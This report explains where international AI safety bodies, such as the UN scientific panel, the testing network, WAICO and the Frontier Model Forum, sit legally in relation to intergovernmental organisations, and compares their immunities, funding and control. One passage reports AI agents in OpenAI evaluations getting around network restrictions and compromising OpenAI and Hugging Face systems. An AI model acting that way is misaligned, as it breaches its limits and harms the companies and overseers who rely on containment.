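# Where international AI safety bodies sit in relation to intergovernmental organisations

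## What is an international AI safety body, and what does its placement decide?

An international AI safety body is an organisation, panel or network that works across national borders to assess, test or oversee advanced artificial intelligence. Most of these bodies focus on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Few companies can build frontier models, and most of those companies are in the United States and China, but people in every country use the models or could be harmed if one fails. Governments without a frontier developer at home therefore want a way to find out what the models can do.

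Several bodies already exist. The United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel, and government testing institutes run a network. China proposed a treaty organisation based in Shanghai, which is still being set up. The OECD, a Paris-based organisation of mostly wealthy states, works on AI policy with the Global Partnership on AI, a group of governments. The large American developers fund their own non-profit.

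These bodies differ in their work and in their placement, meaning their legal, financial and administrative position in relation to states and organisations of states. If the General Assembly and an AI company each appointed a panel of the same forty people, the two panels would still be accountable to different people, and different people could close them down.

### Five functions

Assessing the science means gathering research findings on AI systems and telling governments what they mean overall. The UN's panel has this job, and its annual report is to synthesise and analyse existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* (2026).

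Testing is more hands-on. A tester gives a model a set of prepared tasks, sometimes with its safeguards switched off, and records what it does. AI safety institutes do this work. They are government-backed bodies that test advanced AI or develop ways of testing it, though some have dropped "safety" from their names. When ten of them launched an international network in November 2024, NIST, the US government's measurement and standards agency, announced the findings of their first multilateral testing exercise.

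A standard is a written technical requirement that many parties agree to use. For example, it might specify how an AI agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks on its own, proves its identity to another computer. A study group at the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecommunications agency, writes security standards. The group's work items on AI agents grew from eight to 25 in a year, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*.

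Verifying compliance means checking whether a state or company keeps to what it agreed. The usual example is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Frontier AI has no such inspectorate. In September 2026 the Finnish president and the Norwegian prime minister launched a call, which 22 leaders signed, for UN member states to explore an institution that could set standards and enable verification. The United States and China did not sign, as Biometric Update notes.

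Finally, a body can share incident reports so that developers can learn from each other's failures and near misses. In October 2026, Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, suggested that interested countries begin with a pilot programme. He compared it with aviation, where investigators study near misses as well as crashes, and his proposal likewise covers failures that harmed nobody (The Independent Singapore, *AI incident reporting is one way for countries to strengthen safety cooperation*).

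Proposals differ on which of these jobs belong together. *Exploring institutions for global AI governance* (Ho, 2023), an early proposal written for the AI developer Google DeepMind, put setting standards and monitoring compliance in one organisation and building scientific consensus in another. Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, split the work differently at the General Assembly in September 2026, pointing to the ITU for standards and to the IAEA for verification. A decent argument for his split is that engineers can specify what records an AI agent must leave behind, but governments have to decide who must comply, who inspects and what the penalty is.

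What a body needs from its placement also depends on its function. An inspectorate can do very little without the right to enter premises, which a panel reviewing published research does not need to do useful work.

### The vocabulary of organisations

An intergovernmental organisation (IGO), such as the UN or the OECD, is an organisation whose members are states. States usually create an IGO by treaty. It has its own organs and legal personality, which means it can sign contracts and agreements, own property, and bring or face legal claims in its own name. An AI safety body without legal personality needs someone else to sign for it when it rents an office or makes a confidentiality agreement with an AI developer.

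A body's secretariat is the permanent staff that prepares its meetings, manages its money and carries out its decisions. Some bodies employ their own secretariat, while others use one provided by a host organisation. A host organisation gives another body a secretariat, premises or the use of its legal status, without necessarily directing that body's work.

The UN panel shows why the word "necessarily" matters. The UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies coordinates the panel's secretariat, with staff from the ITU and from UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the panel's findings need no UN approval. This source is a press release whose media contacts are in that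 same UN office, so it is good evidence of what the rule is but weaker evidence of whether the rule holds under pressure.

An IGO's two main sources of money are assessed contributions, which are membership fees that states must pay, and voluntary contributions, which donors can tie to one project or choose not to repeat. Assessed contributions are more reliable, but only if members pay them. Under Article 19 of the UN Charter, a state that falls two years behind can lose its vote in the General Assembly. The meeting that appointed the AI panel also took note of arrears under that article.

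### Authority, legitimacy and access

A body has authority when others accept its findings, standards or requests without having to be forced or persuaded each time. Legitimacy can mean either the right to be heeded or the belief of those affected that a body has that right. Access is what an examiner may see and do, from ordinary use of a model to testing versions without safeguards, reading internal records and talking to staff.

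An incident in 2026 showed that a body can have access to an AI developer without a public mandate. Between May and July, AI agents in cybersecurity training and evaluations at OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-source AI. OpenAI let three researchers from two American non-profits, METR and Redwood Research, into its headquarters to investigate. METR's 91-page report was the fullest account so far. But *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI dictated the terms. It confined the inquiry to the week of the attack on Hugging Face and had the researchers in its offices for only a few days.

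The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI was in nearly the opposite position. It had a mandate from the General Assembly, and in September it published a brief on the same incident, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*. The brief drew on disclosures by the two companies, METR's investigation and wider research. Its description of these sources doesn't mention the panel itself examining OpenAI's systems.

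METR also gains some authority from this, even though no state appointed it, because a panel of forty independent experts chose to use its findings as evidence. However, the panel could not learn from METR anything that OpenAI had withheld from METR. OpenAI did publish its own, less detailed report on the full two months.

Not everyone accepts the panel's authority, either. According to the United Nations, the United States asked for a recorded vote on the appointments and called the panel a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". It lost the vote 117 to 2. That settles the matter under UN rules, but the objection came from the government with jurisdiction over OpenAI.

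Political scientists usually distinguish three sources of a body's legitimacy, which they call input, throughput and output legitimacy.

Input legitimacy depends on who takes part. The UN panel does well because it has members from every region, while a body made up only of developers does badly. Throughput legitimacy depends on how a body reaches its decisions: whether it is open about its methods, handles conflicts of interest, and keeps any one party from steering the result. Private bodies can try to earn throughput legitimacy. More than 120 technology organisations around the chipmaker Nvidia have drafted a confidential incident-sharing scheme in which no single vendor could control the findings, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*. As of August 2026, the scheme was still only a proposal.

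Output is about results, so a body with narrow membership may still earn respect if its tests catch dangerous faults.

The three can conflict. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, argues that governments need assessments that take account of political realities, while scientists need freedom from political influence. He says institutions that fail to balance these needs lose authority and decline.

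### What placement decides

A body's placement determines who appoints its members, who funds it, who sets its agenda, who can end it, and on what basis it may demand information.

The most visible effect of a body's placement is on who appoints its members or leaders. The UN Secretary-General recommended the panel's 40 members, and the General Assembly appointed them for a term from February 2026 to February 2029. The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' non-profit, has an operating board of representatives from its member firms. In a transgovernmental network, where parts of national governments cooperate regularly without a treaty, each government chooses the head of its own institute and the network has no role in the choice.

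Whoever funds a body often makes its appointments too, though not always. Member firms' fees fund the Frontier Model Forum, according to its *Our mission*, so the companies whose models pose the risks both pay for the body and oversee it. This need not corrupt its technical work, but it means that a finding against a member would have to pass a board on which that member may sit, and outsiders can hardly tell whether such a finding was softened.

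A body's agenda can be set from outside or by its participants. The General Assembly limited its panel to the non-military uses of AI and to reports that inform policy without prescribing it, though within those limits the panel could still produce a brief on a recent incident. In practice, member governments set the agenda of the network of institutes. After a meeting in San Diego, the network dropped "safety" from its name and narrowed its focus to measurement and evaluation, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. A 2024 joint statement, issued when the network was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, had already left members free to conduct and adapt risk assessments as they saw fit. Companies that found a body on their own have even more freedom to set its agenda.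 In September 2026, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning a standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026).

How a body is set up affects how easily it can be ended and how quickly it can start. A General Assembly resolution created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025, and another resolution could abolish it. A government can leave a network by no longer attending. A treaty organisation is harder to dissolve because its members have bound themselves in law, but for the same reason it is slow to start. Representatives of 29 countries signed the agreement on the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2026, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Signing usually commits a state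 to little until it ratifies the treaty, which means confirming it by its own constitutional procedure. China became the first to ratify only in November, as Brasil de Fato's *China é o primeiro país a ratificar criação de Organização Mundial* (2026) reported.

Existing bodies are weakest on the last item, information. A treaty can oblige states to report, and those states can pass laws that oblige companies on their territory to do so too. A General Assembly resolution does not give a scientific panel the power to make companies report. Some national and regional laws require reporting, but they only partly covered the OpenAI incident. Californian officials said that it fell below the state's threshold for mandatory reports. OpenAI did notify the European Union's authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent outside investigation, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier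 AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. As a result, the only outsiders who gained access had been invited.

### The main bodies in December 2026

Not all of the bodies below fit neatly into the five functions. WAICO in particular has very broad aims, and China says the organisation will concentrate on practical partnerships and building capacity in developing countries, according to EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026). WAICO was not yet fully operational in November.

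Membership also changes. WAICO's count of founding members had risen to 38 by then. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI, 2026) listed the network's ten members in July, and they match the founders named in the mission statement of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024). The list of the Forum's six firms comes from a mid-2025 version of the Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* and may have changed since.

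| Body | Founder | Legal form | Members | Main function |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent International Scientific Panel on AI | UN General Assembly, 2025 | Expert panel under a UN resolution | 40 experts in a personal capacity | Assessing the science |
| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | National institutes and the European Commission, 2024 | Transgovernmental network, no treaty | Australia, Canada, EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, UK, US | Developing methods for testing models |
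| World AI Cooperation Organization | Signatory states, on China's proposal, 2026 | Treaty-based IGO, ratification under way | 38 founding members | Cooperation and capacity-building |
| OECD with the Global Partnership on AI | Member governments | IGO, with the partnership inside it | OECD states and other partner governments | Principles and policy advice |
| Frontier Model Forum | AI developers, 2023 | US non-profit (501(c)(6), the tax class for business associations) | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Good practice, safety research and information-sharing |

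## What legal positions can such a body take towards an intergovernmental organisation?

An AI safety body can be part of an intergovernmental organisation, cooperate with one under an agreement, borrow staff and an office from one, or stay separate from all of them. *International AI Institutions*, a literature review covering 49 proposals for new AI bodies, groups them by what the bodies would do. For legal form, it distinguishes only between formal treaty organisations, small secretariats that support a treaty, and informal groups of states such as the G7.

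A finer division helps show who appoints, funds and can close a body. Seven positions cover most cases, from organs that the UN can create and abolish by itself to private associations that no government founded.

### Subsidiary organ of the General Assembly

Under Article 22 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly may set up any subsidiary organ it considers necessary for its work. It does so by resolution, which no parliament has to ratify. Most resolutions need a simple majority of the members voting, but budgetary questions need two-thirds. If all 193 members vote, 97 can create an organ and 65 can block its funding. No state has a veto, so the United States could not stop the appointments to the UN's AI panel.

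The Assembly decides how to fill the seats on an organ. The supporting staff belong to the UN Secretariat. The Secretary-General appoints them under the Assembly's rules, and they may not take instructions from any government. The organ reports to the Assembly and gets its money from the UN budget, voluntary contributions, or both. It ends when the Assembly abolishes it by resolution or lets a fixed term run out.

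An organ of this kind shares the UN's broad immunities. Under the Convention on the Privileges and Immunities of the United Nations (1946), the UN is immune from every form of legal process unless it waives that immunity, and no authority may search its premises. The convention also protects all documents the UN owns or holds, which would include a company's test data in its files. Officials are immune for what they say and write in their work, and so are outside experts on a mission for the UN, even after the mission has ended. The convention binds only the states that have joined it, though most have.

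Experts have needed this protection. In the 1990s, companies in Malaysia sued Param Cumaraswamy, a UN human rights expert, for defamation over remarks in a magazine interview. The International Court of Justice advised in 1999 that he was immune, and the convention required Malaysia and the UN to accept the court's opinion as decisive. An expert who called a company's AI model unsafe might face a similar claim.

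The drawback is that people with a good claim can't sue either. The convention requires the UN to offer another way to settle contract disputes. It also requires the Secretary-General to waive an official's immunity where the immunity would impede justice and a waiver would not harm the UN, but this leaves the Secretary-General judging a complaint against the UN's own staff.

### Specialised agency

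A specialised agency is an organisation with its own treaty, members, head and budget that has joined the UN system. It joins under Articles 57 and 63 of the UN Charter by making an agreement with the Economic and Social Council, a UN organ of 54 states, which the General Assembly has to approve. The UN can start negotiations for a new agency, but states have to conclude the treaty.

One such agency, the ITU, began as a telegraph union in 1865 and became a UN specialised agency in the late 1940s. A conference of all its member states meets every four years and elects the Secretary-General and other senior officials. Each state chooses its financial contribution from a scale. Companies can join as fee-paying "sector members" but cannot vote at the conference. A state can leave with one year's notice.

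The UN has little control over a specialised agency. The General Assembly examines the agency's administrative budget but can only recommend changes, and the Economic and Social Council can arrange to receive regular reports from it. The power to dismiss the agency's head or close the agency belongs to its member states, not to either UN body.

Agencies have a separate immunities convention, which appears in the Union of International Associations' *International Associations Statutes Series*. Its standard clauses give each agency legal personality and much the same immunity from lawsuits as the UN has. But states apply the convention agency by agency, and each agency's annex can change those clauses. A new AI agency would therefore need its own annex and then have to wait for states to extend the convention to it.

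Article 57 also limits an agency's subject matter to economic, social, cultural, educational, health "and related fields". An agency that wrote technical standards for AI would fit easily, but testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon would be closer to arms control.

### Related organisation with a cooperation agreement

Arms control bodies have usually been separate organisations linked to the UN by agreement. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) checks that states destroy their chemical weapons and do not make new ones. It was established by the Chemical Weapons Convention, which entered into force in 1997, and it signed a relationship agreement with the UN in 2000. The International Atomic Energy Agency has a similar agreement.

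In most respects the OPCW resembles a specialised agency. A conference of all its member states appoints the Director-General on the recommendation of a 41-member Executive Council. Members pay assessed contributions based on the UN's scale. The OPCW's immunities come from the convention and from an agreement with the Netherlands, where it is based. The UN cannot close it. A state may withdraw with 90 days' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests.

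The main difference is whom the body reports to. An agency deals with the Economic and Social Council, whereas the OPCW's Executive Council can take a grave and urgent case straight to the General Assembly and the Security Council. The OPCW's arrangement would be more useful if a testing body found that a state was hiding a dangerous model.

The OPCW is also a good precedent for handling trade secrets, since its inspectors visit commercial chemical plants. An annex to the convention sets out how staff must classify and protect what they learn. A special commission hears disputes over breaches that involve both a member state and the OPCW, so a company would probably need its government to bring the case. The OPCW accepts no liability if its staff leak confidential information. Chemical companies have to accept these terms because their governments ratified the convention, but AI developers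 who cooperate voluntarily might want better ones.

### Body hosted by another organisation

The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is a hosted body that makes its own decisions. Its host is the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, an international organisation owned by central banks. The FSB coordinates the work of finance ministries, central banks and financial regulators. The leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, set it up in April 2009.

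The Financial Stability Board (FSB) worked for almost four years before it became a legal entity. In a report to the G20 leaders, the FSB (2012) rejected becoming a treaty organisation "at this juncture" because it wanted to stay flexible and keep deciding by consensus. It recommended an association under Swiss law instead. The FSB (2013) announced the new association the following January, along with an agreement that formalised the support it received from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS).

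The FSB's founding instrument is now the *Articles of Association of the Financial Stability Board* (2025). All members sit in a Plenary, which decides by consensus on the budget, the choice of Chair and Secretary General, and whether to dissolve the association. Any member may leave at any time, with no notice period. The FSB reports on its progress to the G20's finance ministers and leaders, but its policy decisions are not binding.

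A host can provide nearly all of a body's funding and staff. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) hosts the Financial Stability Board (FSB) and, according to the FSB (2026), covered CHF 14.9 million of its CHF 15.2 million costs in the year to March 2026. It also provided offices and computing free of charge. The FSB has no assets and employs nobody directly. An average of 38 people worked in its secretariat, nearly all on BIS contracts. The BIS pays the Secretary General but may not instruct him, because under the articles of association he owes duty only to the FSB.

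The BIS can end its support, but not at short notice. The current agreement runs to January 2028 and then renews automatically for five years unless either side gives at least one year's notice, which means by January 2027.

Immunity is the less certain part of the arrangement. The 2012 plan was for the FSB to get the immunities it needed by operating under the BIS's headquarters agreement with Switzerland. But according to the 2026 accounts, the FSB may face legal claims as a Swiss association, and the BIS promises only "reasonable efforts" to support it. The FSB controls no assets, so a successful claimant could collect little from it.

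### Separate treaty organisation

States can also found an organisation by treaty and leave it outside the UN system. The OECD is one example, and WAICO is meant to become another.

A 1960 convention established the OECD. Every member state has a seat on its Council, which appoints the Secretary-General and adopts the budget. Members pay most of that budget through assessed contributions. The Council decides by mutual agreement, though a member can abstain without blocking the others. The OECD answers only to its members, and a member can leave with 12 months' notice. The organisation's immunities come from a protocol to the convention and from agreements with individual states.

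Founders who set up a body by treaty can choose their partners. They don't need a majority of the UN's members, and they can leave out states they expect to obstruct the work. But each partner has to ratify the treaty, and *International AI Institutions* points to a shift in American policy from treaties towards non-binding agreements. A treaty organisation for testing AI could therefore easily form without the United States, where most of the frontier developers are.

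### Transgovernmental network

A network has no treaty, so there is nothing to ratify. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has a mission statement, which its members can rewrite by agreement. The Basel Committee, a long-established group of banking supervisors, also has no founding treaty.

Each member institute keeps its own head, budget and legal status, and reports to its own government. The network lasts only as long as its members take part, and it has no legal personality. It therefore cannot be sued and has no immunities, although officials may have some protection abroad as agents of their state. A developer that wants all ten members to examine a model has to make arrangements with each institute separately, or with a single institute that may pass on the results.

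Some networks later become more formal bodies. The Financial Stability Board grew out of the Financial Stability Forum, which received its first mandate from the G7 finance ministers and central bank governors in 1999.

### Private body with tasks that states recognise

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which visits prisoners of war and helps victims of armed conflict, is a private association founded in 1863. Its governing assembly consists of 15 to 25 Swiss citizens, who choose their own successors. Most of the ICRC's money comes from voluntary contributions by governments. No foreign government can appoint a member of the assembly or dissolve the ICRC, though donors could withhold their funding.

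States have given the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) public tasks. Under the Geneva Conventions of 1949, ICRC delegates may visit prisoners of war and interview them without witnesses. Switzerland and many other countries have granted the ICRC immunities by agreement. In 1999, the UN's tribunal for the former Yugoslavia refused to hear evidence from a former ICRC interpreter about what he had learned in that job. The ICRC has observer status at the UN General Assembly but does not report to it.

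The ICRC and the FSB are both associations under Article 60 of the *Swiss Civil Code* (1907), but the ICRC has private citizens as members, while the FSB has central banks and finance ministries. An AI body's status as a Swiss association is therefore almost no guide to who controls it.

Public authorities can also keep some control over a private body. The FSB founded the Global Legal Entity Identifier Foundation, a Swiss non-profit that promotes a standard identification code for parties to financial transactions. The FSB had the right to appoint the foundation's first board and may still appoint or remove a director at any time, though it does not intend to do so in the normal course of business. Governments could ask for the same rights over a private AI testing body in return for recognising its results.

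### A 60-person testing institute in four positions

Imagine an institute with 60 staff that tests frontier models before release. The institute is invented, and so are the following assumptions:

- It has its seat in Geneva and tests models from American developers, who cooperate voluntarily.
- The models stay on the developers' own servers, and the institute keeps only its notes and test results.
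- The treaty version has 20 signatory states and needs 15 ratifications. It then decides by consensus.
- The hosted version is a Swiss association of public authorities from 20 states. It copies the FSB's consensus rule and has an intergovernmental organisation as its host.
- The United States does not join the treaty version.

The FSB costs about CHF 400,000 a year per person. At that rate, the institute would need about CHF 24 million a year before it paid for premises or computing.

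The transgovernmental network is unsuitable because it employs nobody, so the 60 people would have to work for one or more national institutes. The table shows how the institute would fare in four of the other positions. The start-up times are estimates.

| | General Assembly organ | Separate treaty organisation | Hosted association | Private association |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start-up time | 1 to 2 years | 3 to 5 years | 12 to 18 months | 3 to 6 months |
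| Hiring | UN contracts and pay | Own contracts and pay scale | Host's contracts and pay | Own contracts, any pay it can fund |
| Company data | Files inviolable in nearly every country | Files inviolable in member states | Protection depends on the host's agreements | Courts can order disclosure |
| Lawsuits | Immune | Immune in member states | Possible, but few assets to seize | Fully exposed |
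| States able to block it | 97 of 193 at creation, 65 on the budget | 6 of 20 before the treaty takes effect, 1 afterwards | 1 of 20 | None by vote |

**Start-up time.** Under the Swiss Civil Code, an association gains legal personality as soon as its written articles show that it is meant to exist as a corporate body. The private institute would then spend its first months recruiting testers and negotiating with developers. The hosted institute would have to do the same and also find a host. The FSB took almost 15 months to become an association after G20 leaders called for a firmer footing for it in November 2011, and its secretariat was already at work. A new institute would also have to recruit, although it might negotiate faster than 70 financial authorities and organisations.

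For the General Assembly organ, the closest precedent is the UN's AI panel, whose members took their seats about six months after the resolution that created it. The panel did not have to build a testing laboratory, so the estimate for the institute is longer. The Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force in April 1997. A treaty with 20 signatories should enter into force sooner, but states still have to negotiate the text first. They could save time by setting up a preparatory commission to hire staff before the treaty takes effect, as the OPCW's founders did.

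The institute would compete with developers for engineers, but as a UN organ it could not easily pay them more than other UN staff. The United Nations must put competence first in recruitment, but it must also give due regard to hiring from as many parts of the world as possible. Hiring this widely could make the staff more acceptable to governments that distrust American testers, but it could also slow the search for people who have worked on frontier models.

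American recruits would be expensive for the hosted institute. BIS salaries are exempt from Swiss income tax, but American citizens still owe tax to the United States, and the BIS reimburses them. These reimbursements cost the FSB CHF 1.6 million in its last financial year, about a tenth of its total expenses. The private institute could pay whatever its donors would fund, but if those donors were developers, the testers' salaries would come from the companies whose models they test.

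A body's legal position affects how well it can keep company data confidential. Suppose a rival company is suing a developer and asks a court for the body's test results on that developer. A General Assembly organ could refuse, because its archives are inviolable. A private institute would have to contest the request in court, and a confidentiality agreement with the developer would not normally defeat a court order. A treaty organisation would be protected in a Swiss court if Switzerland had joined it, but not automatically in an American court.

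Immunity protects the institute's copies, but American courts and agencies can still reach the originals on the developer's servers. Immunity also does not stop a tester from leaking results to a government or a competitor. To judge that risk, a developer would look at how the institute vets its staff and limits access to its files, which any of the four versions could do well or badly.

**Exposure to lawsuits.** A developer could lose months of sales if the institute wrongly reported that the developer's model can help design a biological weapon. The developer could challenge the UN organ only through the dispute procedure that the UN offered. It could try suing the treaty organisation in a California court, since the United States would owe that organisation no immunity unless it granted some separately. It could also sue the hosted association, but the staff and equipment would belong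 to the host, which probably has immunities of its own.

The private institute would have to protect itself by contract and insurance. Before testing starts, it could ask every developer to waive the right to sue. Developers might well agree if their customers or insurers wanted to see the test results, but less readily if the tests were only a favour to the institute. Without such a waiver, a small institute would have a reason to soften its reports, even if it expected to win in court.

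The legal forms differ in how easily states can block them. If six of the 20 signatories refuse to ratify the treaty, it cannot take effect. Once it is in force, any single member can block a decision under the assumed consensus rule. Any member of the hosted association can do the same from its first day, because under the FSB's rule a decision passes only if no member objects. The association's host could also decline to renew the support agreement. The General Assembly organ is much harder for one government to stop, and the private institute does not need any government's vote.

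### What legal form cannot settle

In all four versions, the United States could stop the tests without casting a vote, by banning American developers from showing unreleased models to foreigners. The developers could also stop the tests by declining to take part. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues) lists access to models as a main difficulty for a joint safety research project, and leaves open whether the project should be a new institution or part of an existing one. Only a law that made testing a condition of release would remove the developers' choice, and in practice it would have to come from a state with jurisdiction over them or from a market too large for them to leave.

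Expertise is a separate problem. Hausenloy and Dennis (2023), in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, observed that safety expertise and computing power were concentrated in a few companies, mostly American, and concluded that a UN body should build norms and consensus and not take on technical regulation. Their argument is weaker now that several governments have testing institutes with skilled staff, but it still applies to an institute that has to recruit 60 people from scratch, even if its charter grants generous immunities.

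A body's voting rule is also a separate choice from its legal form. *International AI Institutions* lists the choice between consensus and majority voting as an open question for any new AI body. The hosted association in the example could adopt majority voting in its articles, so that no single member had a veto. But governments that expected to be outvoted would probably stay away, perhaps including those with frontier developers.

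## What does a scientific panel gain and lose by being created by the United Nations?

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI first met in March 2026. The benefits of belonging to the UN General Assembly include members from every region, founding terms that no state voted against, and a regular audience of governments. But the panel started late, it is not allowed to assess military AI, and the United States, where most frontier developers are based, has formally objected to it.

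### What resolution 79/325 set up

In September 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted the Global Digital Compact, a non-binding agreement on digital technology, and decided to create a scientific panel on AI. Governments then spent most of a year negotiating the panel's terms. The Assembly adopted them without a vote in August 2025, in resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*.

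The panel publishes an annual report and can also publish thematic briefs whenever it considers them necessary. Its members elect two co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize.

The Secretary-General had to hold an open call, so others besides governments could nominate candidates. The ITU, UNESCO and the UN's technology office reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, according to Citizen Portal's *UN announces independent international scientific panel on AI approved by General Assembly*, a machine-written summary of a UN briefing. The Secretary-General then had to balance the list of 40 by region, gender and level of technological development. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, and the United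 States, China and Germany each have two members.

The ban on military topics became stricter during the talks. An early draft, the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), only recalled that the Compact dealt with non-military matters. By July 2025, the draft limited all of the panel's activities to the non-military domain, and the final text kept that wording. In its first report, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) took this to exclude chemical and biological misuse of AI in military contexts. The panel can therefore study whether a terrorist group could use AI to make a pathogen, but probably not whether an army could.

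The same resolution created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting of governments, companies, researchers and others that lasts up to two days. The panel presents its annual report there. The UN scheduled the first full Dialogue for Geneva in July 2026, alongside the ITU's AI summit, and the second for New York in May 2027. The Dialogue has no power to make rules. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs, who summarise what participants said. In 2027, the co-chairs will also consult governments to find "common understandings" on priorities for AI governance.

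### The vote on the members

The Assembly had adopted the resolution without a vote, but six months later it voted on the list of members. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China, according to WTOP's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* (2026). Seventy-two of the UN's 193 members did not vote.

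The American representative said that the UN should concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid, and should not try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that will decide economic and strategic competition. The panel, however, cannot regulate anything. A stronger objection would be that scientific assessments tend to provide a basis for later rules, as they did with climate change, so a government opposed to global AI rules has reason to object early.

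Ukraine supported the panel and objected only to the expert whom Russia had nominated. Its representative said this person had close links to Russian institutions and helped manage a leading state-owned bank. The Assembly voted on the list as a whole, so Ukraine could not reject one name without withholding its support from the other 39. The United Nations account of the meeting records no explanation from Paraguay or Tunisia.

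### Who may guide the panel and who runs its office

Tony Oweke, the former negotiator for developing countries, described the talks for the Council on Foreign Relations. His bloc wanted governments to have some link to the panel so they could give it guidance on administration and governance. The bloc also wanted governments to have more say in nominating experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for governments to influence the panel.

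The outcome was mostly what the richer countries wanted. The General Assembly can hear from the co-chairs up to twice a year and give its views, but it cannot instruct the panel or edit its reports.

The developing countries had a reasonable case, though. Experts who choose their own questions may choose the ones that matter in places with a large AI industry. After the vote on the panel's members, China asked the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue, and Iran said that developing countries must be heard. Under the IPCC's rules, governments could have written such a request into the outline of a report, but they cannot require this panel to take it up.

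Governments agreed more easily that the UN bureaucracy should stay out of the science. Oweke writes that UN bodies with overlapping work on AI compete for shrinking donations, lobby governments to strengthen their own mandates at other UN bodies' expense, and give self-serving advice about the rules. Member states were unwilling to give the secretariat to the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies, the UN's technology office. They asked the Secretary-General to draw on the whole UN system, including an existing working group of UN agencies on AI.

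The technology office still got the most important part of the job. The panel's first report lists 21 people as its secretariat, and nine of them work in that office, including its head, Amandeep Singh Gill, who coordinates the secretariat. These nine handle coordination, fundraising, logistics and communications. Nine rapporteurs come from five other parts of the UN, and three editors come from the United Nations University, a UN research body.

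The editors answer to the panel on the content of its reports and to their university only on administration. This arrangement is a sensible safeguard, because an editor who answered to a UN manager on wording could alter a finding without anyone noticing. It doesn't cover the choice of whom the panel meets or how a press release summarises its findings.

The resolution also left the panel without rules of procedure. Oweke blames political expediency, saying governments adopted a vague text because they couldn't agree on detailed principles. The British representative asked the new members to agree among themselves on how to write reports, use evidence and handle disagreements, and to publish what they decided.

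### What government approval would have added

The World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme founded the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its members are 195 states, not individual scientists.

Governments are involved in an IPCC report from the start, when they help define its questions. Scientists then assess the evidence in working groups, relying mainly on peer-reviewed literature. The AI panel couldn't rely on peer-reviewed work to the same extent, because researchers publish much of the important work on frontier models without peer review. Its first report cites preprints, news articles and documents from AI developers alongside journal papers.

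Governments also review the IPCC's drafts, and their delegates must then agree on every sentence of the summary for policymakers. The scientists remain responsible for the much longer underlying report. Resolution 79/325 does not provide for government review or approval, so the AI panel can publish a report as soon as its members are satisfied.

The main benefit of government approval is that governments share responsibility for the findings, so a minister can't easily dismiss a sentence that the ministry's own delegates accepted. The process also teaches officials about the subject and introduces them to their counterparts abroad. *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI's Risks* (Pouget, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, describes this process as politically valuable in itself.

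Even governments that have approved a panel's report may later refuse to endorse it. In October 2018, governments approved the summary of an IPCC report on global warming of 1.5°C. Two months later, at a UN climate conference in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to let the conference "welcome" that report.

Approval also takes time. A full IPCC assessment typically takes five to seven years, although negotiating the summary is only part of that. If the AI panel had finished a five-year report in July 2026, it would have begun in July 2021, more than a year before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and governments would have been asking about a technology that few of them had seen.

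The other disadvantage is softer wording. In 2014, governments removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by national income from an IPCC summary, although the data stayed in the longer report. Pouget and colleagues note that critics have also accused the IPCC of making its predictions too optimistic for the sake of compromise.

Delegates would have plenty to disagree about on AI. The panel's first report puts 75% of the computing power of the largest known AI clusters in the United States and 15% in China, and warns that such concentration could enable "authoritarian capture". It's hard to imagine delegates approving that warning in a session where every government has to agree.

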